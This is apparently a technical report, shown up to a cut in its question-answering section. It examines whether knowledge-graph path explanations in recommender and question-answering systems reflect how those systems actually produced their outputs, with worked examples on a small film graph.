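# Faithfulness of knowledge-graph path explanations in recommenders and question answering

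## What a path explanation claims, and what would make it faithful

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network in which entities such as people, films or drugs are nodes and the named relations between them are edges. Film services, online shops and question-answering systems use these graphs, and many explain an output by showing a chain of facts, such as "you watched this film, and its director also made that one." A path explanation is such a chain, or a sentence built from it. Readers can check every link, which is much of its appeal. But the chain between a viewer and a film exists whether or not the system used it to choose the film, and someone who sees only the chain can't tell whether the system used it.

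One fact in the graph is a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity). Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, give (Insulin, treats, Diabetes) as an example, and mention that Freebase, a large public graph, has hundreds of millions of triples. Eight are enough here. They concern a viewer named Ana and three films:

- (Ana, watched, Alien)
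- (Ana, likes, science fiction)
- (Ridley Scott, directed, Alien)
- (Ridley Scott, directed, Blade Runner)
- (Ridley Scott, directed, Gladiator)
- (Alien, has genre, science fiction)
- (Blade Runner, has genre, science fiction)
- (Ridley Scott, born in, South Shields)

A path is a chain of triples leading from one entity to another. *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2024) measures a path's length in hops, one for each relation, and lets the path cross a relation in either direction. Three paths of up to three hops lead from Ana to *Blade Runner*. The director path, which matters most below, goes through *Alien* and Ridley Scott. Another goes through *Alien* and science fiction, and the shortest goes only through science fiction, which Ana likes. Only one path of up to three hops leads from Ana to *Gladiator*,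 and it also goes through *Alien* and Scott.

### What each kind of system displays

A recommender system uses a record of who watched or bought what to estimate how relevant each untried item is to a user, then displays the items with the highest scores. Many recommenders compute these scores from embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that represent users, items, entities or relations. A knowledge graph adds facts about the items to the record. A system that recommends *Blade Runner* to Ana might then fill in a template: "because you watched *Alien*, and Ridley Scott directed both."

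A knowledge-graph question answering system takes a question in ordinary language and looks for the entity that answers it. To answer "Which director made both *Alien* and *Gladiator*?", the system has to find the two film nodes, follow the "directed" relation back from each, and return the node where the routes meet. The path explanation is the route from *Alien* to Ridley Scott to *Gladiator*.

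*Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) breaks GraphRAG, short for graph retrieval-augmented generation, into three steps. An AI model first turns a collection of texts into a graph of triples, a step called extraction, which introduces its own errors. The system then retrieves the nodes, edges or paths relevant to a question, and a language model writes the answer from them. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) studies the agentic form, in which the model explores the graph by itself, choosing which node to look at next, and finishes with an answer and a short list of citations. Asked about *Alien* and *Gladiator*, such a system would write a sentence naming Ridley Scott and cite the two "directed" triples. A language model also has parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can answer from its weights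 without being given any facts. Most current models could name Scott without a graph, a problem this report returns to later.

### Five properties that often go by one name

Researchers have used "faithful" for several different virtues of an explanation, and a path can have some of them without the others.

The easiest claim to check is graph validity, which means that every triple in the path exists in the graph. Balloccu and colleagues define a "path faithfulness rate" as the share of generated paths that pass this check. The check is useful because a language model trained to write paths can invent links. But it only compares the path with the graph, so it doesn't show how the recommender arrived at the film.

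A valid path can still be false, because the graph may be wrong. For example, an extraction model could easily credit James Cameron, who directed *Aliens*, with directing the first film, *Alien*, too, and a path through that triple would be false even though the triple is in the graph.

The facts in a path should also support the output, meaning that they give a reader who accepts them some reason to accept the output. The path from Ana to *Alien* to Ridley Scott to South Shields is valid and true, but it gives no one a reason to watch a film. In question answering, the facts can prove the answer, while in recommendation they can only count in a film's favour, since many people who like *Alien* dislike the rest of Scott's work.

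Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a human reader. An explanation can be plausible without being valid or true. Balloccu and colleagues showed 164 people explanations for film recommendations, some of which contained corrupted links, and only 23.3% of participants spotted the errors.

The remaining property is faithfulness, which here means that the model used the path to produce its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. From here on, this report uses the word only in that sense.

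Suppose the film service ranks films by how many people played them this week. *Blade Runner* tops the list, so the service recommends it to Ana. A second program then searches the graph for a path from Ana to the film and displays the one through the director. Every triple in the path is in the graph and true. The shared director is a decent reason for someone who watched *Alien* to try the film, and Ana may well find it convincing, but it didn't affect the choice. If *Gladiator* had topped the list, the second program could have displayed the same sentence with only the title changed. This is a post hoc explanation, which means that it was produced after the output was fixed, by a step that had no part in choosing that output.

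Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe the same gap for systems that cite documents in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A model that already holds "Berlin" in its weights can answer a question about Germany's capital, then find and cite a document that agrees. The citation is correct and looks identical to one from a model that got the answer from the document. To test whether this happens in practice, they pasted short phrases that Command R+ had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", into other documents without any context. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was relevant to the question but previously uncited. This evidence is indirect, since the pasted phrase might itself alter how the model works, but the result is hard to explain if citations record where an answer came from.

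Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition does not require support, which is an advantage for graphs. If a system followed the false Cameron triple and displayed it, its explanation is faithful even though the answer is bad, and an engineer trying to repair the graph would want that explanation.

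Jacovi and Goldberg warn that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also warn that when a design's makers describe it as inherently interpretable, that claim needs the same tests as any other. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. If the service had picked *Blade Runner* because people who watch *Alien* tend to watch it next, the director path would be faithful in its first link, Ana's viewing of *Alien*, but not in the two links that run through Ridley Scott.

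### Why one might expect paths to be faithful

There is reason to expect more from a path than from other explanations. A path has the same form as one possible calculation, since a program that moves from Ana to *Alien*, then to Scott, then to *Blade Runner* leaves exactly that path as its log. A paragraph written by a language model has no such fixed relation to the steps of a calculation. Paths also consist of separate, named facts, so an engineer can delete one and run the system again, which is not possible with "matches your taste". In their survey *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the main strength of graph paths as their "structured and causal character".

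Calling these paths "structured" is fair, but calling them "causal" seems to conflate a dependence between items with the cause of a recommendation. One path in the survey links a recommended course to another course through the relation "prerequisite". That is a real dependence between the courses, but it doesn't show what happened inside the recommender. Liang and colleagues also place graph paths under post hoc explanation, which they define as explaining results after the model has completed its predictions. A step that runs after the output cannot have caused it. But they also discuss two of the same systems, EGRec and MKRLN, under the opposite heading, among models with explanation built into the design. We therefore cannot tell from the survey's categories whether a given path was a cause.

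Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite verdict years earlier in *PRINCE*. They wrote that one family of path methods, which presents plausible connections between users and items, offers "merely post-hoc rationalization, and not actual causality". By their account, some paths do trace the true cause, but they stop doing so when the provider protects other people's privacy by leaving out paths that run through their purchases. The two verdicts are compatible if they concern different systems, in which case how a system was built matters more than whether it displays a path.

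### Removing facts and keeping facts

Faithfulness depends on what caused the output, so the natural test is to intervene on the evidence. Cited evidence is necessary if removing it changes the output. It is sufficient if keeping only that evidence leaves the output unchanged.

Ghazimatin and colleagues define an explanation in terms of necessity, as the smallest set of a user's own actions whose removal would change the top recommendation. In their example, the system recommends a backpack to a shopper because she bought hiking shoes, reviewed a camera and rated a power bank. Without those three actions, it would have recommended an iPad.

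Deletion takes more work with embeddings, because a trained model's parameters still carry a triple's influence. Removing the triple from the graph after training may therefore change nothing. Lonardi and colleagues, who study models that predict missing triples, define a necessary explanation as the smallest set of triples whose removal, followed by retraining, lowers the prediction's rank the most. Sufficiency is even harder to test by retraining, because a model trained on only three facts has too little to learn from. Researchers often instead attach the cited facts to a new entity and check whether the prediction's score rises for it.

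Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, express both ideas as probabilities. Applied to a graph, their method would start from many altered copies of it. If *c* means "the path is intact" and *y* means "the system recommends *Blade Runner*", the path's sufficiency is P(*y* | *c*), the share of copies containing the path that still yield the film. Its necessity is P(*c* | *y*), the share of copies yielding the film that contain the path. They write that a factor is necessary to the extent that it covers all the possible pathways to an outcome. A single path in a well-connected graph can therefore have low necessity, because other paths can lead to the same film.

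The film graph is small enough to work this through by comparing two recommenders. The one that counts plays doesn't use the graph. The other counts paths of up to three hops from Ana to each unseen film and recommends the film with the most paths.

| Facts left in the graph | Recommender that counts paths | Recommender that counts plays |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | *Blade Runner* (3 paths, *Gladiator* 1) | *Blade Runner* |
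| All except that Scott directed *Alien* and *Blade Runner* | *Blade Runner* (2 paths, *Gladiator* 0) | *Blade Runner* |
| Only the three facts in the director path | *Blade Runner* (1 path, *Gladiator* 0) | *Blade Runner* |
| All except the two facts about *Blade Runner* | *Gladiator* (1 path, *Blade Runner* 0) | *Blade Runner* |

In both systems, the director path fails the necessity test, because deleting the two director facts doesn't change the recommendation, and passes the sufficiency test, because keeping only that path doesn't change it either. Yet the path supplied a third of the winning score in one system and had no influence in the other. The two systems' results differ only in the last row, where no route to *Blade Runner* remains.

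The sufficiency test is also easier for the path to pass than it looks. Keeping only the director path deletes the fact that Scott directed *Gladiator*, and if that fact is restored, the path-counting recommender ties the two films. Watson and colleagues hold that an explanation always contrasts what happened with some alternative. If Ana wants to know why she got *Blade Runner* and not *Gladiator*, the answer is the genre, because both films have the same director.

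A study of long documents gives some idea of how often spare routes might spoil a removal test in real graphs. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked at questions whose answers appear more than once, say in a chart and again in a sentence restating it. They masked the location that a benchmark listed as the evidence, and then every location they had found. Across four models, 41–56% of the correct answers survived the first masking but failed under the second. A tester who stopped after the first would have wrongly concluded that the document was irrelevant to those answers. Masking every copy avoids that mistake but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, can't show which copy the model read. Similarly, deleting all the routes to *Blade Runner* can show that the graph mattered, but not which route the model used.

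A language model can also answer from parametric knowledge, which remains when triples are deleted from the graph. If every triple about Ridley Scott is removed and the model is asked who directed *Alien* and *Gladiator*, it will probably still name him, whether or not it relied on those triples when they were there. Terrenzi and colleagues therefore first put their questions to the model without any graph, and drop the ones it gets right (5 of 30) before they begin removing anything. This filters out answers the model has memorised whole, but it is less effective for two-step questions where the model knows one of the steps.

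Philosophers call the underlying problem preemption. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire on seeing the first pull her trigger. The first assassin's shot kills the dictator, but he would have died without it because the second would have fired. David Lewis, who gave the best-known counterfactual account of causation, answered by tracing the events in between. The death depends on the bullet in mid-flight, and the bullet depends on the first assassin, while no such chain leads back to the second. In a recommender or question-answering system, the events in between are the computations the program performs after reading the graph and before producing its output.

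## Where the path enters the calculation in recommender systems

Published designs usually describe a recommender's fixed order of computation in enough detail to show where the path enters. Some programs rank the films first and then look for a path to display. Others compute the score from paths, or follow paths to find films to score. A path found after the ranking can't have affected it, but using a path earlier doesn't prove that it mattered, because a program can read a path and barely use it.

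### Paths found after the ranking

Rajpurohit and Patel (2026), in *X-KGRank*, describe a film recommender that keeps ranking and explaining apart. It uses LightGCN, a neural network that mixes each user's embedding with those of the films the user has rated, and each film's embedding with those of its raters. After three rounds of mixing, every user *u* and film *i* has a list of 128 numbers, **e**<sub>u</sub> and **e**<sub>i</sub>. The film's score for that user is the inner product of the two lists:

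*s*(*u*, *i*) = **e**<sub>u</sub> · **e**<sub>i</sub>

The program multiplies matching entries, adds up the results and sorts the films by the total. No path appears in the formula. The paper's full title mentions re-ranking by a language model, but in the system it describes, the language model only writes explanations and does not change LightGCN's ranking.

The path search comes next, and only for the less popular half of the catalogue (1,855 of 3,704 films). For the popular half, the language model gets no path and explains the film from parametric knowledge. For the rest, the program tries four things in turn:

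1. It looks for the shortest path in the graph between the user and the film.
2. If there is none, it connects them through a shared genre.
3. If that fails too, it uses a "co-rated" link, which joins two films that the same people have rated.
4. If the graph offers nothing at all, it returns a placeholder edge.

Rajpurohit and Patel include the placeholder because the language model needs something in its prompt, and they call it the weakest grounding of the four. A placeholder isn't a fact in the graph, so an explanation based on one isn't even graph-valid.

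In one of Rajpurohit and Patel's demonstrations, a user asks for a mind-bending thriller with plot twists. A text-matching program supplies the candidates by comparing the request with titles and genre tags. It returns *What Lies Beneath*, which fits the request, and *Twister*, a film about storm chasers tagged "thriller". The path search then produces the same path for both: the user gave *Girl, Interrupted* four stars, and user 90 gave it three. Rajpurohit and Patel blame the user's short history, which sends the search through the same well-connected film every time. Whatever the cause, a path that is the same for both films can't explain why the system picked either one.

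A path found after the ranking can still cite a fact that contributed to the score. LightGCN trained on 988,129 ratings, and a user's four-star rating of *Girl, Interrupted* would be among those that shaped the user's embedding. Genres also had an influence, because each film's embedding starts as an encoding of its title and genre. But the average user in this dataset has about 165 ratings, and the path search picks one without any information about how much it affected the score.

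Because the search needs only a user's history and a recommended item, it works with any recommender. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Explanation Metrics in Recommender Systems with LLMs* (Zanon, da Rocha and Manzato, 2025) applied the same explanation methods to six recommenders, including one called Most Popular, which recommends the most popular items. Researchers therefore do generate attribute paths for recommendations that no attribute influenced, as in Ana's *Blade Runner* example.

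ExpLOD, one of the methods that Zanon and colleagues compare, scores each attribute by how many of the user's past items and recommended items share it, and favours attributes that are rare in the catalogue. In their example, three attributes connect *Saving Private Ryan* to films the user has seen, and ExpLOD chooses Tom Hanks because that attribute appears in the fewest films in the catalogue. The only input from the recommender is its list of recommended items. Zanon and colleagues then ask language models to choose paths for the whole list at once, so that the explanations mention recent viewing, well-known attributes and a variety of reasons. These criteria are sensible for readers, but none of them concerns how the recommender worked. In the same year, *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) described agreement with the recommender's actual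 decision process as critical but underexplored.

Newer systems have mostly improved how the path is chosen without changing where it enters the calculation. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) takes the target item as given, scores each path to it by how well it fits the user's interests, and penalises entities that connect to almost everything. *MMP-Refer* (2026) also starts from a user and an item, retrieves paths between them and has a language model write the explanation. ChatGPT wrote its reference explanations from users' profiles and reviews, so they describe why a customer liked an item rather than why the recommender suggested it.

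### Many paths pooled into one score

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs for Recommendation*, put the paths before the score. Their system, KPRN, collects every path of up to length six between a user and an item. An LSTM, which is a neural network that reads a sequence one element at a time, goes through the entities and relations of each path and gives path *k* a score *s*<sub>k</sub>. KPRN then pools the scores:

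*g* = log Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*s*<sub>k</sub> / γ)

The last step converts *g* into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that the user will choose the item. The setting γ controls how much the strongest path dominates. When γ is close to zero, only that path counts, and when γ is very large, all paths count equally. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 10 on film data and got the best recommendations at 1.

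Suppose KPRN's LSTM scores Ana's three paths to *Blade Runner* at 1.2 for the director path and 1.0 and 0.9 for the other two, with γ at 1. The exponentials are 3.32, 2.72 and 2.46, which add up to 8.50, and the pooled score is the logarithm of that sum, 2.14. The director path contributes 39% of the sum. Without it, the sum would be 5.18 and the pooled score 1.64, and the estimated chance that Ana chooses the film would fall from 0.89 to 0.84.

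The 39% comes from the same formula as the score, which makes it more informative than most importance weights. If the other paths keep their scores, removing a path with weight *w* lowers the pooled score by exactly −log(1 − *w*), so a weight of 39% means a drop of 0.50 and a weight of 90% would mean a drop of 2.30. Deleting the path's triples from the graph may also remove other paths that run through them, and retraining would change every score. Whether the drop changes what Ana sees depends on the runner-up's score. Without its director path, *Blade Runner* loses first place to *Gladiator* if *Gladiator* has a pooled score of 1.8, but keeps it if *Gladiator* has 1.5.

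So a KPRN path can be a partial cause of the recommendation, and KPRN can calculate how much it contributes. If the film service displays only one path, it leaves out the rest of the cause. Wang and colleagues trace the recommendation of *Shakespeare in Love* to a user through three paths and single out one for its high contribution of 0.356, which is only slightly more than the 0.333 each path would have if all three contributed equally. That path and one of the others each run through another viewer's history, and Wang and colleagues say that the behaviour of other viewers played a pivotal role. Yet the sentences they propose to show the user mention an actor shared with *Rush Hour* and a similarity to *Titanic*, but not the other viewers.

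Pooling also gives a film a higher score for having many paths, even if each one is weak. Ten paths that score 0 each pool to 2.30, more than the 2.14 from Ana's three good paths. The true explanation for the 2.30 is that many paths lead to the film, which no single path can show.

Every path from Ana to *Blade Runner* begins with Ana's embedding and ends with the film's, so the LSTM could score all three highly because of their two ends and make little use of Ridley Scott in the middle. Wang and colleagues didn't test the middle entities separately, but they did retrain KPRN without the relations. The share of test cases with the right item among the top five fell from 0.676 to 0.635 on film data, but only from 0.717 to 0.712 on music data. They suggest the drop was smaller for music because that data has fewer paths that differ only in their relations. An explanation from the music version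 may therefore distinguish "sung by" from "written by" even though including the relations hardly affected the model's accuracy.

Other recommenders blend the paths together more thoroughly. *KGAT* (2019) updates each node's embedding from those of its neighbours, using learned attention weights to decide how much each neighbour contributes. After a few rounds, *Blade Runner*'s embedding includes some information from *Alien*'s, passed through Scott, along with contributions from every other nearby node. A program can follow the largest weights back from a film and display the result as a path, but the model computes the score from the blended embeddings. KGAT's conclusion lists connecting this spread of information to the decision process as future work that could open the way to explainable recommendation.

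Filtering paths for readability can widen the gap between the explanation and the calculation. *PAGSL* (2026), which recommends scholars to one another, learns which links matter and then drops paths through very well-connected nodes. For one pair of scholars, this keeps a path through "Internet of Things" and removes those through "Statistics". The remaining path is more informative, but if the link through "Statistics" raised the score, the explanation now omits the cause.

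### Walking the graph to the item

In *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation*, Xian, Fu and colleagues (2019) wanted the path to come before the item. Their system, PGPR, starts at the user and walks along the graph, and if the walk ends at an item, it can recommend that item. PGPR is still widely used. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) used it to produce the film paths that 14 language models then turned into readable explanations.

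PGPR learns to walk by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries many walks and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Its state at each step consists of the user, the entity it has reached and the recent steps of the walk. An action is a choice of one link leading from that entity to one it hasn't visited. Popular entities have thousands of links, so PGPR first keeps the 250 that score best for this user according to a set of embeddings. The reward comes only at the end of the walk. It is zero if the walk ends anywhere other than at an item, and otherwise it is

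*R* = max(0, *f*(*u*, *i*) / max<sub>j</sub> *f*(*u*, *j*)), where *f*(*u*, *i*) = (**u** + **r**) · **i** + *b*<sub>i</sub>

Here **u**, **r** and **i** are the embeddings of the user, the relation "purchased" and the item, and *b*<sub>i</sub> is a number that can raise an item's score for every user. Dividing by the user's best score over all items *j* keeps the reward between 0 and 1. The formula does not depend on the route, so every walk from Ana to *Blade Runner* earns the same reward.

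To make recommendations, PGPR runs a beam search, which extends only the most probable partial walks. In most of the experiments it kept the 25 most probable first steps, then the five most probable continuations of each, then the single most probable third step from each of those, for 125 walks. It discards walks that don't end at an item. When several walks reach the same item, it displays the most probable one. Finally, it sorts the items by reward.

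That last step matters for faithfulness because the probability of a walk determines which path the user sees, while the embedding score determines which item comes first. Suppose PGPR gives a probability of 0.28 to the path from Ana to *Gladiator* and 0.12 to the director path to *Blade Runner*, with rewards of 0.6 for *Gladiator* and 0.9 for *Blade Runner*. It recommends *Blade Runner* first, although the path to that film is less probable. If a path through science fiction with a probability of 0.10 replaced the director path in the beam, *Blade Runner* would keep its reward and its rank, and only the explanation would change. But if no walk in the beam reached *Blade Runner*, the film would drop out of the list however high its embedding score.

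The path therefore admits an item to the shortlist and does not set its rank there. Admission is a substantial matter in PGPR, as the figures that Xian and colleagues report for four Amazon product categories make clear:

| Category | Items in the catalogue | Items reached per user | Paths per reached item |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDs and vinyl | 64,443 | 121 | 1.4 |
| Clothing | 23,033 | 37 | 1.6 |
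| Cell phones | 10,429 | 58 | 2.0 |
| Beauty | 12,101 | 37 | 1.6 |

For a buyer of beauty products, the walks narrow about 12,000 items to 37, and the embedding score then picks and orders the ten that the user sees. The beam held fewer than two paths per item on average, so the displayed path was often the only one that reached the item. A truthful caption for a film recommendation would explain both steps, such as "we considered this film because the director of *Alien* made it, and we put it first because its embedding is close to yours."

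Xian and colleagues' claim that in their method, PGPR, "the explanations directly reflect how the decisions are generated" holds for the shortlist but not for the order of the items in it. Even the shortlist depends partly on the embeddings, which prune the links at each step and supply the reward used to train the walker. *Graph Reasoning for Explainable Cold Start Recommendation* (2024) describes a version of PGPR that ties the reward a little more closely to the path by adding a list of approved path patterns to the formula. The list can rule out a type of path, but the rewards for two items reached by approved patterns still differ only because of their embedding scores.

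Xian and colleagues mention in passing that recommending directly from embeddings, with no walk, slightly outperformed PGPR. This fits the reading above, because if the embeddings do the ranking in both systems, the walk acts as a filter that can lose good items. Zhu, Xian and colleagues (2021), in *Faithfully Explainable Recommendation via Neural Logic Reasoning*, later found the same ordering on three other Amazon datasets. For cell phones, the embedding method scored 0.263 and PGPR 0.237 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives more credit for good items near the top of the list. However, when Balloccu and colleagues compared PGPR with CFKG, a recommender of the same embedding type, PGPR did slightly better for films and clearly better for music.

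### Rules that rank, and a network that writes the path

Zhu and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the makers of PGPR, complained that earlier graph recommenders had neglected faithfulness, PGPR included. Their own system, LOGER, has three components. An encoder learns embeddings and estimates the probability *q* that a user will want an item. A logic model works with rules that a program has mined from the graph, such as "a user who watched a film will watch another by the same director." Each rule has a learned weight, and the logic model averages the weights of the rules that support an item and squeezes the average into a second probability, *p*. The third component writes the paths. LOGER ranks items by

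*q* + α*p*, with α set to 0.3

The rules contribute to this score, unlike the routes in PGPR's reward. They also influence *q*, because training alternates between the two models and items that are likely under the rules become training examples for the encoder. But *p* can't exceed 1, so the rules directly add at most 0.3, while the embeddings can add up to 1. *p* also depends on which rules apply, regardless of which entities satisfy them. The director rule would add just as much to *Blade Runner* if someone other than Ridley Scott had made both films.

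LOGER's third component, a separate LSTM, generates the displayed path. In the algorithm in Zhu and colleagues' appendix, this network starts from the user, with the item already given, and keeps walks that follow approved rules and end at that item. Its output does not feed back into the ranking score. The path is therefore post hoc in the strict sense, although the rule it illustrates may have helped to rank the item.

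LOGER can also explain a recommendation with a rule that lowered the item's score. To decide which rules the path should follow, it multiplies each rule's weight by how often the pattern occurs in the user's history, but the ranking score uses the unadjusted weights. Suppose the director rule has a weight of 2 and a genre rule a weight of 1, and both support *Blade Runner*. The average is 1.5, which gives a *p* of 0.82. If Ana's history contains four instances of the genre pattern and one of the director pattern, the adjusted values are 1 × 4/5 = 0.8 for genre and 2 × 1/5 = 0.4 for the director, so LOGER displays a genre path. Yet the genre rule lowered the average, and without it *p* would have been 0.88.

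Zhu and colleagues chose this design partly because they want an explanation to match the user's past behaviour as well as the model's reasoning. Their faithfulness score compares displayed paths with that past behaviour. Multiplying by the user's history helps an explanation match the user's behaviour but makes it harder to match the model's reasoning.

### Paths generated like sentences

In a newer family of systems, a language model writes the path, and the item at the end of the path is the recommendation. PEARLM, built by Balloccu and colleagues, treats each entity and relation as a word. It trains on random walks that begin with a user and an item they have consumed, and end at another item they have consumed. Given "Ana, watched", it might continue with "*Alien*, directed by, Ridley Scott, directed, *Blade Runner*".

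PEARLM uses constrained decoding to keep the model from inventing links, which guarantees only graph validity. Before each word, it checks the possible continuations against the graph and gives zero probability to any word the graph doesn't allow at that point. With the eight triples from Ana's example, only Ridley Scott's three films can follow "Ridley Scott, directed".

PEARLM ranks its finished sequences by the average probability of their words and recommends the items at the ends of the best sequences. The path therefore determines both whether an item is a candidate and where it ranks. With the probabilities from the PGPR example, a ranking by path probability would put *Gladiator* above *Blade Runner*, the reverse of PGPR's order. A film can also move up because the model gave a high probability to the early words in its sequence, such as which film Ana had watched, even though this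 has nothing to do with the film at the end.

It is less clear that the middle of the path affects the recommendation. Balloccu and colleagues ran PEARLM with and without the constraint. Without it, most of the three-hop paths contained a link that isn't in the graph, but the recommendations were no worse, with an NDCG of 0.45 against 0.44 for films and 0.60 against 0.59 for music. If the model relied on true facts about directors and actors to choose films, we would expect worse choices when so many of those facts were false. One explanation is that the user and the watched film largely determine the recommendation, and the model fills in the middle of the path with something suitable. The result doesn't prove this, because a link that is missing from the graph can still lead the model to the right sort of film.

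*SPRIG* (Hangöbl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) builds on a successor called KGGLM, which learns from general paths through the graph before it trains on users. SPRIG ranks items by the likelihood of the whole path, and when several paths lead to the same item, it keeps only the most likely one. KPRN adds its paths together, so removing the best one lowers the item's score in proportion to that path's weight. In SPRIG, the item would instead take the score of its second-best path. If the two paths are about equally likely, the displayed one was hardly necessary, even though it alone set the item's rank.

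SPRIG also changes how items appear in the path. KGGLM gives every film an arbitrary identifier, while SPRIG describes each with three codes derived from the film's content. In the paper's illustration, *Inception* and *Interstellar* share their first two codes, and *Barbie* shares none with either. On film data, SPRIG's NDCG was about 44% higher than KGGLM's. Hangöbl and colleagues attribute the gain to the codes, since both systems use the same graph. But the codes may make the path a less faithful explanation. Suppose the path runs from *Inception*, which the user watched, through its director, Christopher Nolan, to *Interstellar*, which he also directed. The model may have arrived at *Interstellar* because it had just written two of the same codes for *Inception*, in which case the link through Nolan was incidental. Hangöbl and colleagues describe faithful, readable justifications as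 a promising direction "rather than an existing feature of the model".

*ConnectionMind* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design that Meta has put into production, in which a language model moves through a graph of users, friends, groups, creators' pages and videos. For each user, a program first samples a small neighbourhood of the graph, preferring strong and recent connections. At each step, the language model receives its paths so far, the possible next links and a short text description of each node, then chooses which paths to extend and which videos to put forward. Each video comes with the path that reached it. In live tests, the system raised video watch time by 0.43%.

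Much as in PGPR, ConnectionMind can suggest a video only if a path ends at it. But the language model can read a video's description before it chooses the last step. It may pick a video because the description suits the user, and the friend who shared it may have mattered only as a link on the path. The path would then accurately record how the model reached the video, but "because your friend shared it" would be the wrong reason for the choice. An engineer could check this by keeping the friend's link and replacing the video's description with another.

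### The designers' case for building the path in

The designers of these systems object to paths found after the recommendation has been made. Xian and colleagues write that such paths are "detached from the actual decision-making process", which remains as opaque as it was without them. Balloccu and colleagues add that these paths may misrepresent the model's logic, and connect this to European data protection law and the "right to explanation" associated with it. If a company answers a customer's request for an explanation with a path from X-KGRank, the path describes connections in the graph but doesn't explain the ranking.

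Han and colleagues argue that when a recommender compresses friends, groups and creators into one embedding, engineers can't see which of them drove a recommendation, so faults are hard to find. They also think the compression makes recommendations worse. In Meta's logs, the overlap between what users watched and what their contacts watched was concentrated in a few friends, pages or groups, so averaging over all contacts adds noise. A system that has to choose a path must select among those contacts, and engineers can inspect the choice.

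Better accuracy is the weakest argument for building the path into the calculation. PGPR beat the best of seven competing recommenders in all four product categories, by 4% to 65% in NDCG, and PEARLM scored 0.44 for films, compared with 0.31 for KGAT. But Balloccu and colleagues attribute most of PEARLM's advantage to learning its own embeddings. When they started it from ready-made ones, it scored 0.29, below KGAT, although it generated paths in the same way. In the SPRIG experiments, SASRec, which uses only the sequence of a user's past choices and no graph, had a slightly higher NDCG than SPRIG for films and nearly three times as high for music. Hangöbl and colleagues caution that the comparison is inexact, because SASRec ranks the whole catalogue directly while SPRIG can rank only the items its paths reach. That restriction is also a drawback of building the path in, because an item that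 no path reaches can't be recommended.

Finding the path afterwards avoids that drawback. The company can use whichever recommender performs best, and can improve the explanations without changing the ranking. But it can't learn anything about the recommender from the path. If *Twister* turns up in answer to a request for plot twists, X-KGRank's path through *Girl, Interrupted* doesn't help an engineer find out why. With a PGPR path, the engineer could at least see how the film got onto the shortlist, but would still have to look at the embeddings to find out why it ranked so high.

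## Where the path enters the calculation in question answering

A path can prove an answer that the system found some other way, so it is easy to mistake the path for the system's reasoning. In some designs, a database computes the whole answer from the graph, and the path records the reasoning. In others, a language model writes the answer, and the graph supplies anything from a list of candidates to nothing.

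Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, use a question that shows the differences: which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar? Answering it takes two hops, from the award to its winners and from the winners to directors, then a check of each director's nationality. The test cases here are Brady Corbet, an American who directed Adrien Brody in an Oscar-winning role, and Tom Hooper, a British director who directed Colin Firth in his. A correct system returns Corbet but not Hooper.

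### Queries that the graph answers

Semantic parsing, an approach that predates large language models, translates the question into a formal query and runs it on the graph. In SPARQL, a common query language for knowledge graphs, the Oscar question comes down to three patterns with two blanks to fill:

- (Best Actor Oscar, winner, *?actor*)
- (*?actor*, worked with, *?director*)
- (*?director*, nationality, United States)

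The database finds every way to fill the blanks so that all three patterns match triples in the graph, then returns the directors. Corbet is an answer because Brody fits the first blank. Hooper matches the second pattern but not the third.

The filled-in patterns form a path, which is the computation, or at least one successful branch of it. The database may check the patterns in a different order, but it can't return Corbet unless every pattern matches a triple. No language model processes the result afterwards, so parametric knowledge can't fill a gap in the graph. Steven Spielberg has worked with several winners, including Tom Hanks and Daniel Day-Lewis, so deleting the link to Hanks would not remove Spielberg from the answer. These alternative paths are less of a problem than they were for Ana's films, because the database can list them all.

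The path doesn't show how the system came to write this query. A model might translate "American" as "born in the United States", which would exclude directors who became citizens later. A reader who sees the relation names can catch that substitution, but can't see why the model made it. The model could also have recalled Spielberg first and then written a query that returns him, and the record of the query would look the same.

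Queries also fail often. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, object that generated queries may break the rules of the query language or return nothing. Even a correct query returns nothing if the graph lacks a fact it needs. These failures are the main reason for having a language model write the answer.

### Retrieved paths and a language model

RoG, the system that Luo and colleagues propose, uses the graph to collect evidence and leaves the answer to a language model. It works in three steps:

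1. A version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, which they trained for the task, reads the question and writes three relation paths, such as "winner, then worked with". These plans name no entities in between.
2. A program starts from the entities in the question and retrieves every chain of triples that fits one of the plans.
3. The model reads the question and all the retrieved paths as text, and writes the answer.

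They express this as a probability. For a question *q*, a graph *G* and a possible answer *a*,

P(*a* | *q*, *G*) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(*a* | *q*, *z*, *G*) · P(*z* | *q*)

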